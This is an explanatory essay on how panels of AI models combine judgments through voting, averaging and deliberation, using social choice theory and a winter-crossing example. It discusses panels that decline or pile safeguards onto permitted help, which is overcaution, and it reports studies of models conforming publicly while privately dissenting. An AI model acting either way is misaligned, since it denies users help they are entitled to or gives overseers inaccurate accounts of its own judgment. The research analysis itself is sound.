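# When a panel of AI models settles on an answer that none of its members would choose

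## What does it mean for a panel of models to choose something none of its members would choose?

An AI panel combines the judgments of two or more AI models, called its members, into one decision using a fixed procedure, called its combination rule. Developers use panels to grade other models' output, answer research questions and, more recently, work through decisions on which reasonable people differ. Occasionally a panel settles on something that no member would have picked alone. The phrase "no member would have picked it" can mean at least five things, and whether the result is a defect depends on which one is meant.

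### How developers build panels

Grading is the best-established use of model panels. Developers routinely have one language model score another's answers, but the scores depend on things that should not matter. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) lists three known biases: a model judging answers tends to favour the one it reads first, the longer one, and the one from its own model family. The usual remedy is to use several judges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes a typical design, in which judges from different model families decide by majority. A unanimous verdict counts as high confidence and a two-to-one verdict as medium.

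The hope behind using panels goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. But models do not err independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on the standard language task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges is roughly *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same skill.

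Some panels write instead of grading. In the Council feature of Microsoft's Researcher, a tool for office research, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report. A third model then summarises where the two agree and diverge, according to the Microsoft blogger gauravanand (2026) in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*. CIOL reports that in Model Council, from the AI search company Perplexity, three models answer the same query and a separate model merges their replies into a single answer that also marks the differences. Panel members can also share one underlying model. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) gave three expert personas to copies of one Llama 3 model and had them debate test questions.

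There are four basic ways to get one decision out of the members, and many systems mix them.

Members can vote by each backing one answer (simple voting), ordering the answers from best to worst (ranked voting), or backing as many as they like (approval voting). In cumulative voting, each member divides a fixed number of points among the answers, 25 in the experiments of Kaesberg and colleagues. These details have large effects. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of their debates because the models often approved every answer. A voting rule can also include a veto. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) tried four ways of combining models that grade legal answers. The best one assigned a red label if any judge did, and otherwise followed the majority.

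If the members give numerical scores, the rule can combine them by taking the mean or the median, which is the middle score. Scores of 0, 100 and 100 have a mean of about 67, which no member gave, and a median of 100, which two members did. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, takes the median of three judges so that one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot skew the result. When a judge is excluded because it comes from the same company as the model under test, the benchmark takes the mean of the remaining two scores, since two judges have no majority.

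Members can also bargain, trading proposals until they accept one. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposed personas, such as minimising cost and maximising quality, and up to seven turns to find a concrete plan. In training, an agreed plan could earn a reward of up to five, and a failure to agree earned zero. That zero is the fallback, the result if the panel reaches no agreement. A bad fallback gives both sides a reason to accept almost any deal.

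Finally, members can deliberate by reading one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own before the decision. Some systems then take a vote. Others continue until enough members agree, which may mean a bare majority, two thirds or everyone. *L-MAD* (2026), a comparison of debate structures for legal reasoning, found that requiring consensus generally beat voting when the models were large. With small models, consensus did worse than voting, and members often adopted the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was badly flawed.

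### The winter crossing

Suppose that an adult asks an AI assistant for help planning a solo crossing of a mountain range in winter. The trip is legal, and it could kill the person making it. A panel has to choose among three responses:

- F: full guidance, with the risks stated once.
- P: partial guidance, with route details withheld and the warnings repeated.
- D: declining to help.

If some members would choose F on their own and others would choose D, they disagree about how much help to give, and P is the middle option because it offers an amount of help between the two.

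Models trained on the same principles could well disagree about this request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, aims to maximise users' autonomy and to "avoid being paternalistic". For advice that may lead to injury or death, it also has the model weigh the level of risk and the skill a user would need to manage it. In one example, a user asks for help with a chainsaw for the first time, and the approved answer recommends professional guidance and gives no instructions. In another, a user with a loose grip on a kitchen knife asks about chopping technique, and only recommending a professional counts as unhelpful. A winter crossing is at least as dangerous as using a chainsaw, but the person asking may be an expert, so one member could find support for F in these rules and another for P or D.

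To judge what a panel has done with its members' views, we need each member's preference ranking (an ordering of all the options from best to worst), not just their favourite. Here are two possible panels of two members each.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | If the panel chooses P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | F, then P, then D | D, then P, then F | Each member gets its second choice |
| Panel B | F, then D, then P | D, then F, then P | Each member gets its last choice |

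The members of Panel B might rank P last because half a route plan could send someone up the mountain worse prepared than a complete plan or a plain refusal would.

An outcome is Pareto-dominated when every member prefers the same available alternative to it. In Panel A, member 1 prefers F to P and member 2 prefers D to P, but a move to either would leave one of them worse off, so P is not dominated. In Panel B, both members prefer F and D to P, so P is dominated. The two panels have identical first choices, so someone who recorded only what each member picked alone could not tell whether P was a sensible compromise or a blunder.

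### Five meanings of "nobody would choose it"

Each of the following could lie behind the complaint, and each has a simple instance in the winter crossing.

1. The outcome is nobody's first choice. Panel A chooses P.
2. The outcome is an option nobody proposed. One member suggests F, the other D, and the model that merges their answers writes a plan for crossing with a hired guide.
3. The outcome is a set of judgments nobody holds together. By two votes to one each time, a panel finds that the user is experienced, that experienced users should get full guidance, and that this user should not get it.
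4. The outcome is Pareto-dominated. Panel B chooses P.
5. The outcome is more extreme than any member's view. Every member alone would state the risks at least once, and after a discussion the panel hands over the route with no warning at all.

It is often fine for a panel to choose an answer that is nobody's first choice. In Panel A, F is the worst option for member 2 and D is the worst for member 1, so choosing P avoids both members' worst options. Many good human decisions are compromises like this. The choice is a problem only if something else is wrong. For example, P might serve the user badly, or the panel might choose it only because its rule favours the middle option whatever the members think.

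A panel can reasonably choose an option that nobody proposed. The crossing with a guide may be better than anything the members suggested, and negotiation is partly meant to find such solutions. But no member has ranked the new option, so nobody knows whether the members would accept it until someone asks them.

When a panel votes on separate questions, the results can form a combination that no member holds, as voting theory explains. That combination may be perfectly acceptable if it is consistent. But if it contradicts itself, as in the example of the experienced user, it is faulty even if the decision is a good one, because the panel's stated findings no longer support that decision.

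A panel's answer can be correct even when it is more extreme than every member's view, though such an answer is suspicious. Suppose two members start from even odds that the user is competent, and each then sees a different, independent piece of evidence that raises its estimate to 70%. Someone who had both pieces should be about 84% sure, higher than either member. This depends on the members having separate evidence, and Kohli's result suggests that models often have much less of that than their number implies. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), the nearest experimental case, six models judged moral dilemmas alone and then in discussions of two or three. In dilemmas about directly harming one person for the benefit of more people, all six found the harm more acceptable in groups. This shift does not by itself show that a group went beyond its most permissive member.

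Pareto domination is the strongest of the five charges. Disagreement among the members cannot excuse it, because they would all have preferred the same alternative. If a panel is supposed to act on its members' judgments at all, Panel B fails by its own standard when it chooses P. However, members sometimes agree on a choice for reasons that contradict one another. This is called spurious unanimity, and such a shared preference deserves less weight.

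### Solo choices, changed minds and giving way

All five meanings depend on comparing the panel's choice with what its members would choose alone. For that comparison to work, the members have to be given the same options, facts and wording as the panel. If an experimenter asks each member only whether to help or decline, and then lets the panel choose among F, P and D, the panel's choice of P will look like something no member wanted, even though no member was offered it.

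*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) kept the list of options fixed. Four copies of a model faced 480 workplace and compliance scenarios and had to proceed, block, or defer the case for review. They chose first alone and then again after reading ambiguous comments attributed to colleagues. The study looked for a machine counterpart of the Abilene paradox, Jerry Harvey's 1974 name for a group that goes along with a plan its members privately do not support, and found many cases. After the comments, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 61.2% for Gemini-3.5-Flash and from 77.0% to 29.2% for the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. Across nine models, between 9.8% and 47.3% of scenarios went from at least three correct members to at most one.

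This experiment comes closest to Panel B's mistake but does not demonstrate it. The researchers scored decisions against a correct answer and did not collect rankings, so a group that moved from right to wrong did not necessarily choose an answer that all its members liked less. They also wrote the comments themselves, so the members did not create the false impression of agreement.

When a panel deliberates, a member that starts at F and ends at P may have changed its mind or merely given way. If another member points out that a storm is coming, and the first now ranks P above F, its earlier solo choice is out of date and no longer counts against choosing P. If it still ranks F first and says P only because the others do, the panel may reach a decision that its members reject. Social psychologists call the first private acceptance and the second public compliance. *Believed but Not Said*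 (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in models by asking each member for its own answer in a call that the other members cannot see. It notes that earlier studies that made this separation mostly found compliance, with models agreeing in the discussion but keeping or returning to their own view in private.

Conformity, a member's tendency to adopt answers that others have already given, can mean treating those answers as evidence or simply giving way to the group, and studies have found signs of both. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conform most on the tasks they find hardest, as one would expect if they treat the group's answer as evidence. But in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models tended to conform more when the vote was public. Making the vote public adds no information about the question, so this looks like giving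 way. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents a private dissenting belief and found that they went along with the group anyway. GPT-4o did so 86.9% of the time when its instructions described the group's opinion and set it the goal of fitting in, and 66.1% of the time when both were removed.

Sheshanarayana and colleagues also showed the members what the others had actually decided alone. Eight of the nine models then returned to within two percentage points of their solo accuracy. This recovery doesn't establish that the members had only been giving way to an imagined majority, because the decisions they were shown were mostly correct, and a model that simply follows the majority would have recovered too. Comparing each member's private rankings from before and after the discussion would come closer to settling which explanation is right.

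## When does averaging give an answer nobody holds, or overturn one that everybody shares?

Suppose three judges check whether a legal memo makes a required point, marking 1 for yes and 0 for no, and their marks are 1, 1 and 0. The median is 1, which two of them gave, but the mean is 0.67, which none of them gave. That is a minor fault, but a panel that averages its members' beliefs and values separately can choose an action that every member opposes.

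### Verdicts and estimates

*DLawBench* takes the median of its three judges' scores, partly to avoid numbers like 0.67. The judges make many yes-or-no decisions about each consultation, such as whether the model asked the client a particular question, and a judge's score is the share of points it marks as met. An appendix describes the median as the counterpart of a majority vote for such scores, but the two can give different results. If a memo has three required points and each judge finds a different one missing, every judge scores it 0.67, so the median is 0.67, but a majority vote on each point would pass all three.

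The benchmark's researchers calculated what the mean would have given in place of the median, and many scores changed. On the share of legal issues that a memo addresses, the two differed by 0.066 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.05 in 51.3% of cases. On the share of necessary questions that the model asked, they differed by more than 0.05 in 50.3% of cases. For the measures that depend more on matching facts, that figure was between 26% and 29%, so the choice of rule matters most where the judges need professional judgement. Some of these differences within single consultations will cancel out in a model's overall score. However, the two best models are only 0.016 apart on the main score for legal reasoning, so a small remaining difference could change their order.

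A mean that no member gave can still be a good answer. If three members estimate that the winter crossing takes 9, 10 and 14 hours, the mean of 11 hours is a sensible estimate, because there is a true figure and the members' errors partly cancel. A verdict on the memo has no such middle, because the memo either makes the point or does not. The three responses to the winter crossing are closer to verdicts. Suppose a developer codes full guidance as 100, partial guidance as 50 and declining as 0. If one member chooses full guidance and the other chooses declining, the mean is 50 and the panel gives partial guidance. This happens even in Panel B, where both members rank partial guidance last, because the mean uses only their first choices.

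Even for estimates, the mean has a weakness. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, consider judges that are right on average most of the time but sometimes fail and return a score unrelated to the answer. Let *y* be the true score, *N* the number of judges, *aᵢ* the probability that judge *i* fails, and *mᵢ* its average score when it does. The panel's mean score is then, on average,

*y* + (1/*N*) × Σ *aᵢ*(*mᵢ* − *y*).

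Suppose the true score is 4 out of 5, but each judge produces a garbled answer 10% of the time and the software records those answers as 0. The expected mean is 3.6, regardless of the number of judges. Adding judges reduces random noise, at least if their errors are not too closely correlated, but it does not reduce this bias.

Across 13 models, Acharya and colleagues found unreadable output in 0.59% of cases on one set of questions and 3.38% on another, where the smallest model failed a third of the time. They then planted faulty scores to test the mean. With 40% of scores replaced by extremely large numbers, the mean's typical error was about 4,951 on a scale from 0 to 4, though a simple check that scores lie within the scale would have removed most of it. When the faulty scores were all zeros, the mean did almost as well as a more robust rule, and when the added errors were random and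 unbiased, it did slightly better. The case against the mean is therefore strongest when judges fail in a consistent direction and weak when they are only imprecise.

### When the median fails too

The median is safe on a single scale, but it can fail when a panel has to settle several things at once. Suppose a reply about the crossing could warn of avalanches, cold and getting lost. Each of three members would give a different warning in full and leave out the other two. If 1 stands for a full warning and 0 for none, the members are at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The median on each dimension is 0, so a panel that takes each median separately gives no warning, although every member would have given one.

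Whether the members would all prefer another reply to the median depends on how they compare replies. Suppose that each prefers the reply closest to its own in straight-line distance. The median reply, which has no warnings, is 1 away from each member's reply. The mean reply, which has a third of each warning, is √(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9), or about 0.82, away. All three members prefer the mean, so the median is Pareto-dominated.

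Now suppose each member instead adds up the differences on the three dimensions. The reply with no warnings still differs from each member's choice by 1, while the mean reply differs by 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or about 1.33. All three members now prefer the median to the mean, so the mean is the dominated choice. As with Panels A and B, we cannot tell from the first choices alone which result is the mistake.

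If a rule picks the point with the smallest total distance from the members, no other point can be closer to all of them, because its total would be smaller. Taking the median in each dimension finds such a point when members measure distance by adding up the differences across dimensions. For straight-line distance, the point is called the geometric median, which Acharya and colleagues recommend for panels of judges. For the three members above, the geometric median is the same as the mean.

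The geometric median also handles faults spread across several scores better. If the true scores on two qualities are 2.5 and 2.5 out of 5, a faulty judge might give 0 and 5. Each score is possible on its own, but the pair is far from the other judges' scores. In a test where the researchers replaced 30% of the score sets with random mixtures of the highest and lowest marks, a panel of three small models had a typical error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. Taking the median of each quality separately also did worse than the geometric median. With no planted faults, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's. These experiments measure accuracy against reference ratings and do not show whether a panel's members would accept the result.

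### Averaging beliefs and values separately

Suppose the hiker has set off and missed a check-in. A two-member panel must decide whether to alert mountain rescue without the hiker's request. Both members rate the harm of an alert at 1, counting the intrusion and the possible false alarm. They disagree about how likely the hiker is to be in trouble and how much good a rescue would do if so. Each multiplies the chance of trouble by the benefit of a rescue, subtracts the harm of an alert, and favours an alert if the result is positive.

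| | Chance of trouble | Benefit if in trouble | Expected gain from an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Averaged panel | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 − 1 = +1.5 |

Neither member would alert anyone, but the averaged panel calls out the rescuers, which is a Pareto-dominated choice. Neither member changed its answer or deferred to the other.

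The extra 1.6 comes from views that no member holds. Multiplying the two averages is the same as averaging four combinations of a chance and a benefit. Two are the members' own, each worth 0.9, and the other two combine one member's belief with the other's value. Member 2's belief with member 1's value is worth 0.1, but member 1's belief with member 2's value is worth 8.1, which raises the average to 2.5. The same mistake can occur in a risk assessment that averages likelihood and severity scores separately and then multiplies the results. A panel can also make it without an explicit formula, because models sometimes average without being instructed to.

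With equal weights and an agreed cost, this kind of averaging can overturn a shared decision to leave the hiker alone but never a shared decision to intervene. If both members favour an alert, each one's chance times benefit is above 1. The two mixed combinations, which pair one member's chance with the other's benefit, then multiply to more than 1, so they add up to more than 2, and the average of all four combinations must be above 1. The direction of the error depends on what is uncertain, because averaging exaggerates the uncertain stake. When that stake is a danger to the user, averaging favours intervention. If instead an alert had a certain benefit of 1 and the members disagreed about the chance and size of some harm it might do, averaging could overturn only a shared decision to intervene.

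The result also depends on how the panel compares its members' values. The table uses the cost of an alert as the common unit. Suppose the panel instead sets the benefit of a needed rescue at 1 for both members. Member 1's cost is still 1, but member 2's becomes 1/9, because it values a rescue at nine times the cost of an alert. The average cost is now about 0.56. With a 0.5 chance of trouble, the panel's expected gain from an alert is about −0.06, so it does not alert anyone, even though neither member's beliefs or preferences have changed. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) uses a scale of this sort, from 0 for a member's worst outcome to 1 for its best. A panel that averages values has to choose a scale, and the members' preferences don't determine which one is right.

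### Why no better formula fixes this

A different scale rescues this decision, but other decisions would still go wrong. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, proved that the conflict is general. They considered groups that choose whatever has the highest expected value, and asked for four things:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
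- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- If the members all hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
- The group never makes a Pareto-dominated choice.

They found that a group can meet all four conditions only if its beliefs are always those of one particular member, whom social choice theorists call a dictator. Even that may not be enough. If the rescue panel adopts member 1's belief but still averages the benefits, it gets 0.9 × 5 − 1 = +3.5 and alerts the rescuers anyway.

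Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result for one fixed set of members, so the problem arises even when a rule doesn't have to work for every possible panel. The members and the group must all follow Leonard Savage's axioms, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, by which a person acts as if weighing values by probabilities. If the group must also follow every unanimous preference, one member determines the group's beliefs or its values. If that requirement also covers cases where some members are indifferent, no rule works. The theorems hold however the group weights its members' values, so changing the scale of those values does not avoid the problem.

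These results assume that the members differ in both beliefs and values. According to an earlier version, *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993), the impossibility can disappear if either the beliefs or the values are identical. In the rescue panel, for example, if both members put the benefit at 5, each refuses to alert only when it puts the chance of trouble below 0.2. If both refuse, the average of their probabilities is also below 0.2, so the panel refuses too. Models that share the same values can therefore average their probabilities without overturning a unanimous choice of this kind.

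The theorem still largely applies to AI models, even though they do not reason by Savage's axioms. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) covers a much wider class of preferences, including those of people who dislike not knowing the odds. If the group's preferences also belong to this class and respect unanimity, the members' preferences can be combined only when everyone maximises expected value and has the same beliefs.

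A panel can avoid the problem by averaging its members' final results instead of their inputs. The mean of −0.1 and −0.1 is −0.1, so the rescue panel stays out, and a panel that averages this way will always follow its members when they agree. However, it no longer has one belief and one set of values behind its decisions. It can report each member's probability of trouble, but no single probability explains what it did. For many purposes this matters little, though it is a problem if the panel has to justify its decisions or update them consistently as new information arrives.

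### Does the members' agreement deserve respect?

All these results assume that a unanimous preference should bind the group. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) argues that often it should not. Mongin imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some citizens think the bridge will end their traditional way of life, and they welcome that. The rest love the old ways and think the bridge will bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but for opposite reasons, and at least one group is wrong about what will happen.

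Mongin argues that a decision-maker needs reasons, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The decision-maker has to look at why people want the bridge, and here their reasons conflict. So their agreement is no reason to build it. He adds that it is no reason to refuse either.

The rescue panel has the same structure. Member 1 chooses not to send the alert because it judges that a rescue would do little good, even though the hiker is almost certainly in trouble. Member 2 makes the same choice because it judges that the hiker is probably fine, although a rescue would do a great deal of good if he weren't. Each rejects the other's reason, so on Mongin's view their agreement does not rule out sending the alert. That doesn't show that the alert is right, and the panel still needs a reason to trust the average.

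Dietrich gives a case where overruling everyone looks much better. Two gentlemen are deciding whether to fight a duel, and each puts his own chance of winning at 85%. The first values winning at 1 and dying at −5, so he expects to gain 0.1. The second values winning at 1 and dying at 0, so he expects to gain 0.85. Both therefore want to fight. If the group averages their beliefs and values, each man has an even chance of winning and the expected result is −0.75, so the group decides against the duel. The men agree to fight only because each overrates himself, and averaging corrects that mistake.

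Averaging beliefs, however, can lose information that the members hold between them. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, then say how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose that a tenth of the balls are white and that both people draw one. Each knows only their own draw, so each sees a 10% chance that the other also drew white and the number is even, and the average is 10%. But an observer who hears both answers can work out that both people drew white, so the number is certainly even. Mongin notes that the problem in this example goes away if the two people hear each other's first answers and think again.

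When an averaged panel learns something new, its decision can also depend on whether it averages before or after updating. In Dietrich's story, the group finds out that the second man does not have the better weapon. If the group updates its earlier averages by the normal rules of probability, it expects to gain about 0.08 from the duel and should now fight. If the two men update their own beliefs and the group then averages them, it expects to lose about 0.19 and should not fight. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, a group avoids this conflict only by using geometric averages of beliefs, which multiply the members' probabilities and take a root. Geometric averaging would not change the rescue panel's decision. By symmetry, the geometric average of 0.9 and 0.1 is again an even chance once the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, so with a benefit of 5 the panel still alerts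 the rescuers.

### Weaker rules about unanimity

Several economists have tried to keep the part of the Pareto principle that seems right and drop the rest. In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that a unanimous preference should bind the group only if its members also agree on the relevant probabilities. With that change, the impossibility disappears, and a rational group should average both its members' beliefs and their values. The rescue panel's members disagree about the chance of trouble, so their refusal does not bind the panel under this condition.

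*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) keeps more of the principle, excluding agreements that work only as bets. If Ann thinks the oil price will probably rise and Bill thinks it will probably fall, both may be glad to bet, but no single belief would make the bet attractive to both. But an inventor who gives her start-up a 90% chance and an investor who gives it 30% can sensibly do business, because the deal would suit both of them at either figure. Unanimity therefore counts if all the members would still want the same thing under some shared belief. The rescue panel passes this test. If both members put the chance of trouble at 0.1, member 1 expects to lose 0.9 from an alert and member 2 expects to lose 0.1, so both would still refuse.

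The same paper mentions a stricter test, suggested by Gabrielle Gayer, in which every member must keep its preference under every other member's belief. The rescue panel fails this test because member 2 would expect to gain 7.1 from an alert if it accepted member 1's figure of 0.9.

| When a unanimous choice binds the panel | Refusing to alert rescue | Fighting the duel |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Binds | Binds |
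| Members agree on the relevant probabilities | Does not bind | Does not bind |
| Some shared belief would support the choice | Binds | Binds |
| Every member's belief would support the choice for all | Does not bind | Does not bind |

The duel passes the shared-belief test because the second man does not mind dying. If both men gave the first a 90% chance of winning, the first would expect to gain 0.4 and the second 0.1. All four tests treat the duel and the rescue alike, so someone who wants to stop the duel but leave the hiker alone needs another way to distinguish them, such as whether anyone affected has asked for help.

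Members could also give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, but members who give the same range can still disagree. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians considering a reform. Both think the chance of one outcome is between 20% and 80%. Ann would gain 30 from that outcome and lose 70 otherwise, while Bob would lose 70 from it and gain 30 otherwise. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good, because each would expect to gain from the reform at some probability within the range. Yet their average result from the reform is −20 whatever happens. An averaged panel would therefore confidently prefer the status quo, a judgment that neither politician would make. Here the average seems right, since the two withhold judgment for opposite reasons.

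### Can this justify paternalism?

If unanimous choices based on conflicting beliefs need not count, someone may overrule people for their own good. Qu (2017) accepts this in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, writing that his criterion "can somehow justify benevolent paternalism". His example is a bet about what is inside a pillow. Alice is fairly sure it is polyester, Bob is fairly sure it is feathers, and they agree that there is a 10% chance of goose down. Qu asks whether any shared belief that keeps this 10% would make both of them want the bet. No such belief exists, so he concludes that society should discourage the bet. He also warns against stricter tests, because they would block many more trades and could depress economic activity.

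This argument doesn't carry over easily to the rescue panel. Alice and Bob are the people who would lose money, and the rule protects them from their own mistakes. The panel's members have nothing at stake, so overruling them isn't paternalistic towards them. Alerting the rescuers may be paternalistic towards the hiker, though, who has not been inconsistent about anything. A flaw in the models' reasons for leaving the hiker alone does not show that the hiker would want a rescue. Under Qu's own test, the panel's refusal would stand, because the members don't agree on any relevant probability that would rule out a shared belief of 0.1.

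There is still a serious case for overruling the members, because their shared refusal could easily change. Member 2 would want to alert the rescuers if it put the chance of trouble anywhere above one in nine. If member 1 has seen a storm warning that member 2 has not, member 2 is refusing only because it lacks that information. Once it reads the warning, the two will openly disagree about how much a rescue is worth. If instead member 2 has a message from the hiker saying that all is well, both members may settle on 0.1 and refuse for compatible reasons. Averaging 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.5 in both situations, so the panel would do better to find out why the estimates differ before combining them.

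The benefit figures may also be estimates of a fact, such as how much rescuers could do in this weather or how much this hiker would want their help. One member may well be right about the danger and the other about the benefit, so combining the average chance with the average benefit is a reasonable guess. The averaged panel might then be right to make the call even though neither member would. But if the members know these facts and disagree only about how much weight to give a person's wish to be left alone, there is no true figure between 1 and 9 for the average to approach. The panel would be overriding a decision both members support because of a value neither holds.

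## How can voting on each part of a decision produce a whole that nobody proposed?

When an odd number of members vote on one yes-or-no question, most of them must have chosen the winning answer. But if a panel votes separately on each part of a decision, the winning answers can add up to a package that no member wanted. For example, three members who each prefer a different warning can end up giving none, because each warning gets only one vote. Taking the median of their yes-or-no marks gives the same result as a majority vote. Voting part by part can just as easily produce a package with too much of something.

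### Three safeguards for the hiker

Suppose a panel of three has agreed to help with the winter crossing and is considering three safeguards: withholding the route, repeating the warnings, and helping only if a guide will lead the crossing. Each member wants two of the safeguards.

| | Withhold the route | Repeat the warnings | Require a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
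| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each safeguard wins by two votes to one, so the panel imposes all three, which no member proposed.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how the members rank the packages. If they judge a package only by how many safeguards differ from their own proposal, the full set is a good compromise. It differs from each proposal by one safeguard, and no other package has fewer differences in total. But the members may all think that three safeguards make the answer useless, because the hiker would get a lecture, an instruction to hire someone and no route. If they would all rather give an answer with no safeguards, the full set is Pareto-dominated.

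A developer who worries more about missed dangers than about needless precautions might let any one member add a safeguard. The best rule in *LeMAJ* treated red labels on legal answers this way. Under this rule, a panel can impose three safeguards even when each member wants only one. If one member wants only the route withheld, another only the warnings repeated and a third only a guide, the panel imposes all three, whereas a majority vote would have imposed none.

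Adding members to such a panel can add safeguards but never remove any. If each member independently votes for a given safeguard 20% of the time, a panel of three imposes it 49% of the time and a panel of nine 87% of the time. The increase would be smaller for real models, since their judgments are correlated.

Some panels already vote part by part. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models from different companies grade answers by voting on each assertion separately. Every pair of judges disagreed on at least 11.1% of assertions, so the majority's set of verdicts may well match no single judge's. That does little harm if each assertion is right or wrong regardless of the others. Safeguards are different because the hiker receives them all in one reply.

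### The paradox of multiple elections

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) is about the same problem in referendums and elections. The paradox occurs when the winning options on each part together form the combination that the fewest voters chose, or one tied for the fewest.

In one of their examples, recast as a panel, eleven members vote separately on four safeguards. Eight members want three of the four, with a different pair leaving out each one, and the other three members want none. Each safeguard passes by six votes to five, so the panel imposes all four. No member wanted all four, and the most popular package, with three supporters, was no safeguards.

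For three parts, Brams and colleagues worked out exactly when a combination wins. Take each package with two of the three safeguards and subtract the votes for its opposite, which has only the remaining safeguard. Call the three results *n₁*, *n₂* and *n₃*, and let *n₀* be the votes for all three safeguards minus the votes for none. The panel imposes all three safeguards if and only if

*n₀* + *n₁* + *n₂* + *n₃* > 2 × the largest of *n₁*, *n₂* and *n₃*.

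In the panel of three, *n₀* is 0 and the others are each 1, so the condition holds because 3 is greater than 2. When nobody votes for the full set, *n₀* is zero or negative, and the condition can hold only if *n₁*, *n₂* and *n₃* are all positive and fairly close in size. So a panel is at risk when its members mostly agree that the reply needs most of the safeguards but split evenly over which one to leave out.

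With only two yes-or-no parts and an odd number of voters, at least one voter must have backed the winning combination. Each winning side has more than half of the voters, so the two sides overlap. The overlap can be small, though. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the NAFTA trade agreement, but only 18% of members voted for both. Another 36% backed only NAFTA, and 32% backed only the budget.

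The best-known real case comes from California, where voters decided 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. Of about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, none matched the winning side on all 28. Brams and colleagues point out that this is not very surprising, because 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations, most of which would get no votes whatever people thought.

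Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are better evidence, since they allow only eight combinations. Voting on each bond separately, the county's voters approved two and rejected the other. Fewer than 6% had voted for that combination, while 26% had voted for all three bonds and 25% for none.

### When everyone would prefer the opposite

The paradox does not by itself show that a result is Pareto-dominated. In *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003) assumed separable preferences, meaning that a voter who wants a proposal to pass wants it to pass whatever happens to the other proposals. They proved that, under this assumption, a voting rule is certain to avoid dominated results only if it always picks a package that at least one voter voted for.

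If at least one voter wanted exactly the winning package, that voter would not prefer any alternative, so the voters could not all prefer a different package. If nobody wanted it, every voter lost on at least one part. Each voter may care more about a part they lost than about all the other parts combined, in which case they would all prefer the exact opposite of the winning package.

In the safeguards panel, member 1 might strongly object to requiring a guide, which many hikers can't afford. Member 2 might object just as strongly to repeating the warnings, and member 3 to withholding the route. Each would then give up the two safeguards it favored to avoid the one it opposed, so all three would prefer no safeguards to the full set, even though each won two of the three votes.

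With three or more parts, or an even number of voters, no rule that treats voters alike and decides every part in the same way can guarantee a combination that someone proposed. With exactly two parts and an odd number of voters, only majority voting can. A panel of two or four models can therefore choose a combination that nobody proposed, even when it votes on only two safeguards. If each member of a two-model panel wants a different safeguard, both votes are tied. Breaking ties in favour of caution imposes both safeguards, and breaking them the other way imposes neither.

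Giving more weight to the better models is not enough to solve this. In *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, Benoît and Kornhauser (2009) studied elections that fill several posts at once, such as sheriff, judge and fire chief, with a separate vote for each. They proved that with three or more posts, the only such system that never produces a dominated result lets a single voter decide everything. The same is true of two posts if at least one has three or more candidates, as when a panel votes separately on how much detail to give (full, partial or none) and on whether to add a warning.

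These theorems show what can happen, but Özkal-Sanver and Sanver leave open how often it does. They also note that majority voting is safe if voters judge a package only by how many parts differ from their own choice, just as the median is safe when members add up the differences. The risk is therefore greatest when members care much more about some parts than others and disagree about which ones.

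### When one safeguard changes the value of another

Members who think that three safeguards together make the answer useless do not have separable preferences, because whether they want one safeguard depends on which others the answer already has. This dependence can make the outcome of voting on each safeguard separately much worse.

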